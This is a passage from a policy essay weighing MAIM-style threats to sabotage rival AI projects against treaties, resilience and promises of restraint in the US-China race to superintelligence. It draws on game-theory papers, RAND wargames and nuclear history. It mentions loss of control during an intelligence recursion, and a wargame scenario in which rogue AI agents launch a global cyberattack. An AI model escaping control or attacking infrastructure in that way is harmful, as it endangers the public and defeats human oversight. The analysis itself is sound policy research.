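The other study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. In its basic game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make matters worse. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible when Root adds existential and other dangers that accumulate over time.

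The two studies reach different conclusions about repetition, so neither should be taken as a general law. In both, restraint depends on the two governments seeing a large shared danger. Root's result also poses a problem for MAIM, because the countries in his basic game carry out the sabotage, whereas a successful threat would make sabotage unnecessary.

#### An agreement may have an expiry date

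Even an agreement that holds at first may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing computing power, doubling the amount every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can catch up or pull ahead, and the less time its rival has to respond. Deterring a breach then takes more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring outweighs what one of the countries gains from the agreement.

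In his main example, a follower that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need only 5.74 months. Cooperation requires this catch-up time to be at least 6.89 months, so it fails after about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last almost 32 months. If monitoring cost twice as much, cooperation would be impossible from the start.

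Gan presents these figures as an illustration and assumes the national gains behind them, so the exact dates mean little. The mechanism still seems sound. An obvious remedy is to limit the annual production of AI chips, as the MIRI draft allows its Council to do. This would slow the process but also reduce the computing available for useful work. The comparison with Natanz is also worrying, because the first UN sanctions in that case took more than four years, while a government in this model would have months.

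### Inspections can help an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is usually the security risk of inspection rather than its financial cost. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but the same information may help its rival attack it. If no level of openness is both convincing and safe, the two sides will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

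After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors searched Iraq for hidden weapons, which took them close to the units that protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence also used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, and their targets included Saddam's security forces. Scher and colleagues cite that campaign as a precedent for Protective Actions. Iraq's experience also shows why a government might refuse to let inspectors in.

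American officials made a similar point about Iran. In July 2015, President Obama's press secretary, Josh Earnest, said that the nuclear deal would improve America's military options because years of inspections would reveal more about possible targets. His statement made the threat of force more credible and may have reassured sceptics in Washington, but it can't have made the inspections more attractive to Iran.

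AI changes this trade-off in two ways. The locations of the largest data centres are already widely known, so inspections would tell an attacker little about where to strike. But inspectors who examine training code might learn methods worth stealing, or weaknesses that a hacker could exploit. To limit this risk, the MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take data off site and allows more automated checks at sensitive facilities. It also gives the American and Chinese governments everything the coalition's technical body learns, which helps deterrence but is unlikely to reassure the state under inspection.

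Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are deeply integrated and often look identical. Inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell the two apart. Nuclear arms control is easier because the weapons depend on distinctive facilities with few other uses.

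They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep their access to markets. This might well reduce misunderstandings about weapons, but it would do much less about superintelligence, which a company could build for civilian customers and still lose control of.

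The MIRI draft avoids part of the problem because it limits the amount of computing, whatever its purpose. Dodge and Hochberg doubt that even this can work, arguing that nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent the way treaties cap missiles. They think China would cheat while American law would make the United States comply. They would rather deny China advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

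They are probably right about model weights, but less clearly right about computing, since the export controls they favour are possible only because so few companies can make the chips. Their own examples also show how leaky those controls are. Prosecutors in Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Smuggled chips would undermine an agreement too, although both governments would then be looking for them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that advanced AI might help to monitor arms control, but both sides would have to trust it first.

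### Does international law allow preventive force?

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 1996 that declaring a readiness to carry out an illegal attack is itself illegal. The Charter allows two exceptions. A state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and the Security Council may authorise force to keep the peace.

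Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The threat from a data centre that might produce a dangerous system next year plainly falls short of this standard. Israel called its strike on Osirak self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously condemned it, with the United States voting in favour.

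The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treats a cyberattack that destroys physical objects as a use of force. Sabotage that quietly spoils a training run might not qualify, though it could still break other rules. So the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are legally safer as well as less likely to provoke a war.

The MIRI draft claims that the right of self-defence may cover preemptive action, because superintelligence would threaten everyone and could arrive very fast. Few governments would accept that reading today. The UN Charter also prevails over any other treaty, so a coalition could not use its own treaty to give itself the right to bomb a country that had never joined. The Security Council could authorise an attack if it decided that a superintelligence project threatened peace, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain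 and France could each veto the decision. The Council could therefore authorise force against most countries, but not against the United States or China, the two most likely to build superintelligence.

*A More Secure World*, a UN panel's 2004 report, defended this restriction. It argued that a state with good reasons for preventive action should take them to the Council, because allowing one country to act alone means allowing every country to. This is the opposite of the MAIM argument against treaties. If the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre on its own judgement, China may do the same to an American one, and neither will see the other's attack as enforcement.

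Leaders seem to value legal cover, but they can act without it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States won the support of the Organization of American States before its blockade took effect, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that the vote had transformed the country's legal position. But the United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 without the UN Security Council's approval. An attacker that acts illegally may lose allies, bases and sympathy, which raises *C* in the attack condition. Leaders who believed their country's survival was at stake would probably accept those losses.

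States that join an agreement could consent in advance to the use of force against themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers disagree about how far such consent can go, and whether a government can withdraw it at the last moment, as a state that had decided to build superintelligence in secret would almost certainly try to do.

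## Does threatening force make war more or less likely?

A's threat may prevent a war if B believes it and stops its project, but if B carries on, A may feel obliged to start a war that it would otherwise have avoided. MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about which effect is larger.

### Why threats might lead to war

Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM would commit the United States and China to starting a war over ambiguous evidence. Neither could be sure when the other had reached the critical point, so each would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia. He quotes his earlier commentary with Rehman and colleagues, which warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He also thinks MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it, whereas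 MAIM would make a first strike standing policy.

The incentive to sprint that Mazarr describes can also make an accident more likely. Suppose that careful development would take B 12 months, with a 10% chance of losing control of the finished system, while a sprint would take six months, with a 25% chance. (These numbers are invented, like those in the examples below.) If A leaves B alone, B has a 90% chance of success with the careful plan and 75% with the sprint, so it chooses the careful plan. Now suppose that B expects A to destroy the project with a 5% chance each month. The careful plan then has a 49% chance of success and the sprint 55%, so B sprints. The overall chance that B loses control rises from 10% to 18%, even though A may have made the threat to prevent B from losing control.

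B would feel some of this pressure without any threat of attack, as Tan's model of the race to AGI showed.

### The race as the cause

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence. They argue that escalation is unavoidable if rational states take no cooperative measures. It is already the job of intelligence agencies to spy on a rival's AI projects and of cyber commands to prepare attacks on its data centres, so they need little excuse to do so. On this view, MAIM gives some order to attacks that states would otherwise make without warning.

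If each side explained its escalation ladder, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, B could recognise a small act of sabotage as a warning and would know what might follow. Aiming the threat at an intelligence recursion can also make a sprint less attractive than careful development. If careful development carried only a 1% monthly risk of a successful attack, while a sprint still carried 5%, the careful plan would have an 80% chance of success and the sprint 55%, so B would prefer to be careful. In this example, A doesn't have to distinguish the two very well, because the careful plan remains better as long as its monthly risk is below about 4%.

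They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is unilateral and coercive. They regard the bid for total dominance as the aggression and the threat as self-defence. The threatening state may well see it that way. But the developing state could say it was racing only to avoid domination by its rival, so both governments could believe they were defending themselves.

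### Would states attack anyway?

The two views differ most clearly about what governments would do if no doctrine existed. Suppose B has an 80% chance of racing to superintelligence if A says nothing, and a public threat cuts this to 50%. The threat may also make A more likely to attack if B does race, because A's leaders would lose face by backing down.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Chance that B races | Chance that A attacks if B races | Overall chance of an attack |
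|---|---|---|---|
| A is reluctant and makes no threat | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| A is reluctant and makes a threat | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| A is ready to attack and says nothing | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| A is ready to attack and says so | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The announcement more than doubles the risk of an attack when A is reluctant, but reduces it when A was already fairly likely to attack. With these figures for racing, the announcement reduces the risk only if it makes A less than 1.6 times as likely to attack if B races. When A is ready to attack, its announcement is what Schelling called a warning, and B is better off hearing it.

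Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981 and only afterwards announced a doctrine of stopping its enemies from building weapons of mass destruction. Syria later built a reactor despite that doctrine. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided not to. If President Kennedy had publicly promised to prevent a Chinese bomb, President Johnson would have found it harder to let China test one in 1964.

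There is less evidence about AI. In Root's basic game, the United States and China sabotage each other without any doctrine, but that result depends on the model's payoffs. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring sudden and lasting military advantages, but Mazarr says neither government seems to expect this so far. American officials assume their country is ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

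For now, both governments look more like the reluctant state in the table, at least on open attacks, so a public threat to bomb data centres would probably add to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger argument about covert sabotage, which costs less and which agencies could prepare without anyone adopting a doctrine. Leaders' beliefs could change quickly if AI began to transform research. A clear warning might then prevent a war, but only if it came after the government had become willing to act and before its rival had gone too far.

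#### RAND's Breakwater game

Researchers at RAND have begun to study the question with a game called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a race to AGI in which either country might attack parts of the other's AI industry, to secure its own lead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The researchers want to learn under what conditions a competitor would turn to cyberattacks or military force, how beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks that states accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

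RAND presents the results of the early sessions as initial observations and hypotheses, and they shouldn't be read as forecasts. A game's designers decide which moves are possible and what the players know. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article about nuclear wargames, points out that players also bring their own professional habits and tolerance for risk. It argues that part of a game's value lies in how players reach their decisions, particularly if they play it only once or twice. A useful test of the disagreement over MAIM would be to play the same scenario many times, with a declared threat in only half the sessions.

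### How a war could start by mistake

A war could begin even if neither government wanted one, most simply if B mistook an ordinary failure for sabotage. In the earlier example, a failed training run raised B's estimate of the probability of sabotage from 10% to about 23%. If A had announced that it was ready to sabotage such projects, B might have started at 40%. The same failure would then raise its estimate to 64%, and A would be the obvious suspect, even if the real cause was a software bug.

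RAND's exercises suggest that officials under pressure would have trouble working out what kind of attack they faced and who was behind it. In the series reported by Predd and colleagues, RAND ran seven two-hour games in which players acted as American policymakers while China exploited public anger about AI in the United States and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack apart in time to respond. In another exercise in the same series, participants acted as the president's senior security advisers, meeting after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack, and identifying who was responsible emerged as a key need. A government that expected sabotage might blame its rival for such an attack.

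Threats can also lead to war by encouraging secrecy. If B hides its work, A gets worse intelligence and raises more false alarms. Something similar happened with Iraq, which secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons in 1991 and obstructed inspectors for much of the next decade. Saddam Hussein later told an American interrogator that he had been afraid of Iran learning how weak Iraq was. The United States took his evasions as evidence of hidden weapons, threatened war and invaded in 2003, but found no stockpiles. A state hiding a harmless AI project from spies or thieves could likewise seem to be hiding a dangerous one.

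Both sides may also feel pressure to act early. A knows that its threat gives B a reason to speed up its project, so A may decide to strike on weaker evidence. B can foresee this and has even more reason to hurry. Schelling illustrated this kind of spiral in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who surprises an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Inspections could slow the spiral if they showed A that it still had time. But they would have to begin before the crisis, because B would be very unlikely to admit foreign inspectors while it was expecting an attack.

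An understanding between the United States and China might not restrain other countries. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Threatening Russia's own AI projects would do little to deter it, because it would have little to lose. Russia could also sabotage an American project and plant evidence implicating China. That evidence would be more convincing if China had already announced that it was prepared to carry out such attacks.

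If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about Russia, better protection for American laboratories could be dangerous, because it might remove the options Russia prefers to war. But if James Fearon is right that a large nuclear arsenal like Russia's would still deter a state with AGI, Russia could survive coming last in the race to AGI and would have much less reason to start a war.

### Alternatives that rely on resilience

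RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) expects both countries to want to avoid an unwanted war on the way to AGI, but says cooperation will take deliberate diplomatic effort. Some strategists have proposed ways to reduce the danger without threatening a rival's projects.

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and the United States would show restraint in using its new AI capabilities. The two countries might also work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes, including signs that somebody was misusing an AI system or losing control of it, and keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.

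The most important part of the plan is resilience. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, radically improve cybersecurity and prepare the public to cope with disruption. It would also keep many ways to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. Concealing data centres is in some tension with improving intelligence, because if both countries did both, each country's concealment would make the other's intelligence gathering harder.

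His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. Scientific discoveries would still need testing and factories would still need time to make new products, so no single breakthrough would let one country dominate the rest. He expects the main danger to be a growing number of separate incidents, such as an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure. Bombing another country's data centres would be a poor response to most of these. But if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, the preparations made by the United States or China might already be out of date.

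Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy requires less of the rival, because the United States could strengthen its defences alone. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned online review, the plan includes a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, which would help the country respond faster to new threats.

*Analytical Evaluation Report* asks how the intelligence centre could reliably spot dangerous uses of AI in time if, as Rideout argues against MAIM, states can't reliably tell when a rival is close to AGI. A partial answer is that an army usually has to test a new weapon and build it in quantity, which gives spies more to see than research does. The report also objects that Beijing might take American hardening for preparation to break out, and that a country facing a rapid recursion might only postpone its defeat by riding it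 out. Both objections seem fair, but many of these preparations would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, which is an advantage over a threat of war. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), likewise argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a national AI strategy.

### Promising not to use a lead

The state that is ahead could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. A country could instead develop powerful AI but limit how it uses it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" other states, that is, not to use such AI to threaten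 their survival.

In their scenario, the United States is B, the state developing superintelligence, and a rival such as China is A. They argue that the promise would serve American interests even if Americans cared nothing for their rivals, because a preventive war would be extremely damaging even to the winner.

Patell and Guest start with steps that need no major technical breakthrough. The United States could appoint officials with a record of restraint and keep talking to its rivals. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specs of its AI systems, an idea Delaney also raises. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and fuller reports on covert action. Current law lets a president delay telling the intelligence committees about covert action.

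Such laws would need careful wording. One past bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack with AI-designed weapons might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules could also alarm the countries they are meant to reassure, since a public restriction on AI-derived weapons is a sign that the weapons may be coming.

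### Would a dominant state keep its promise?

Like A's threat, B's promise is credible only if B would still want to carry it out when the time came, and by then nobody could stop B from breaking it. Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt that B would. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that becoming dominant would make the rewards for breaking the promise enormous and today's penalties trivial. The second, the type shift problem, is that B's intentions could change, because a new president might take office or the existing one might come to like power.

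Their game theory shows why B can't buy A's trust. Suppose that a preventive war would cost B 100, and that dominating A would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would pay up to 100 to reassure A and avoid the war. An aggressive government would pay at least as much, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of gaining 1,000. A therefore can't tell which kind of government it faces from money that B spends regardless of what it does later.

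A penalty for breaking the promise can work only if it is larger than the gain from domination. With a penalty above 1,000, even an aggressive government would keep its word, so A wouldn't need to know B's real intentions. Ordinary political penalties are unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

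Patell and Guest therefore consider some much more speculative options. B could put something valuable in escrow with a third party and lose it if B broke its promise. For instance, B could house many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if B attacked a rival. This resembles MAIM's idea of leaving data centres exposed, except that B would agree to it and the host would act only after B had broken its word. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, and a dominant B might take them back by force. But B would then have to overpower both the host and the rival, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

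B could also build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. But recognising an attack is difficult, and somebody could trick the weapon into firing without one or not firing during one. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace would only have to detect its location. With either design, A would have to check that B had not tampered with the weapons and was not secretly building ordinary ones.

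The last device is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres when it detects an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the snapback clause in the Iran deal. A false alarm could cripple a country that had done nothing wrong, and a rival would have a strong reason to cause one deliberately. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today, and they don't claim that it should.

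| Proposal | What the leading state promises | What might hold it to the promise once it was dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient Equilibrium | Not to attack its rival's AI progress | The rival's resilience and ability to retaliate; Mazarr expects that neither side will become dominant |
| AGI Rideout | The core strategy needs no promise | Nothing; a rival would have to rely on its own defences |
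| Restraint through laws and model specs | Not to use AI against other states' survival | Reputation, Congress and the AI's own refusals, all of which a later government might get around |
| Restraint through escrow, limited weapons or automatic penalties | The same | The loss of valuable assets or the lack of suitable weapons, if the technology works and the rival can check it |

None of these would fully reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and aggression. But a real government would be much less sure, and might not need full reassurance. Suppose that China puts an 80% chance on AI making a decisive advantage possible, an 80% chance on the United States getting it first and a 70% chance on the United States then using it against China. Multiplying these gives about a 45% chance of domination, which is just enough to justify an attack in the starting case of the attack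 condition, where the threshold was 40%. If American promises reduced the last figure only from 70% to 60%, the chance of domination would fall to about 38% and China would hold back.

The promise may not have to last for ever either. Patell and Guest point out that a rival expecting to catch up needs protection only until it does. This helps with China more than with Russia, which has less hope of catching up.

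The beliefs that make A's threat credible also make B's promise hard to believe. If A's leaders think superintelligence would let B defeat anyone, they have a strong reason to attack and little reason to trust penalties that a dominant B could escape. If they think their nuclear weapons would still work, B's promise is easier to believe, because breaking it would remain dangerous for B, but they also need the promise less.

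Such a promise does not address loss of control, so A could believe it completely and still threaten to sabotage an intelligence recursion. MAIM's narrowest threat is therefore compatible with the kind of restraint Patell and Guest describe, but not with Mazarr's promise to leave the other side's AI progress alone. If B had made such a promise and opened its work to inspection, A would have more reason to see a recursion as a mistake rather than an attack.
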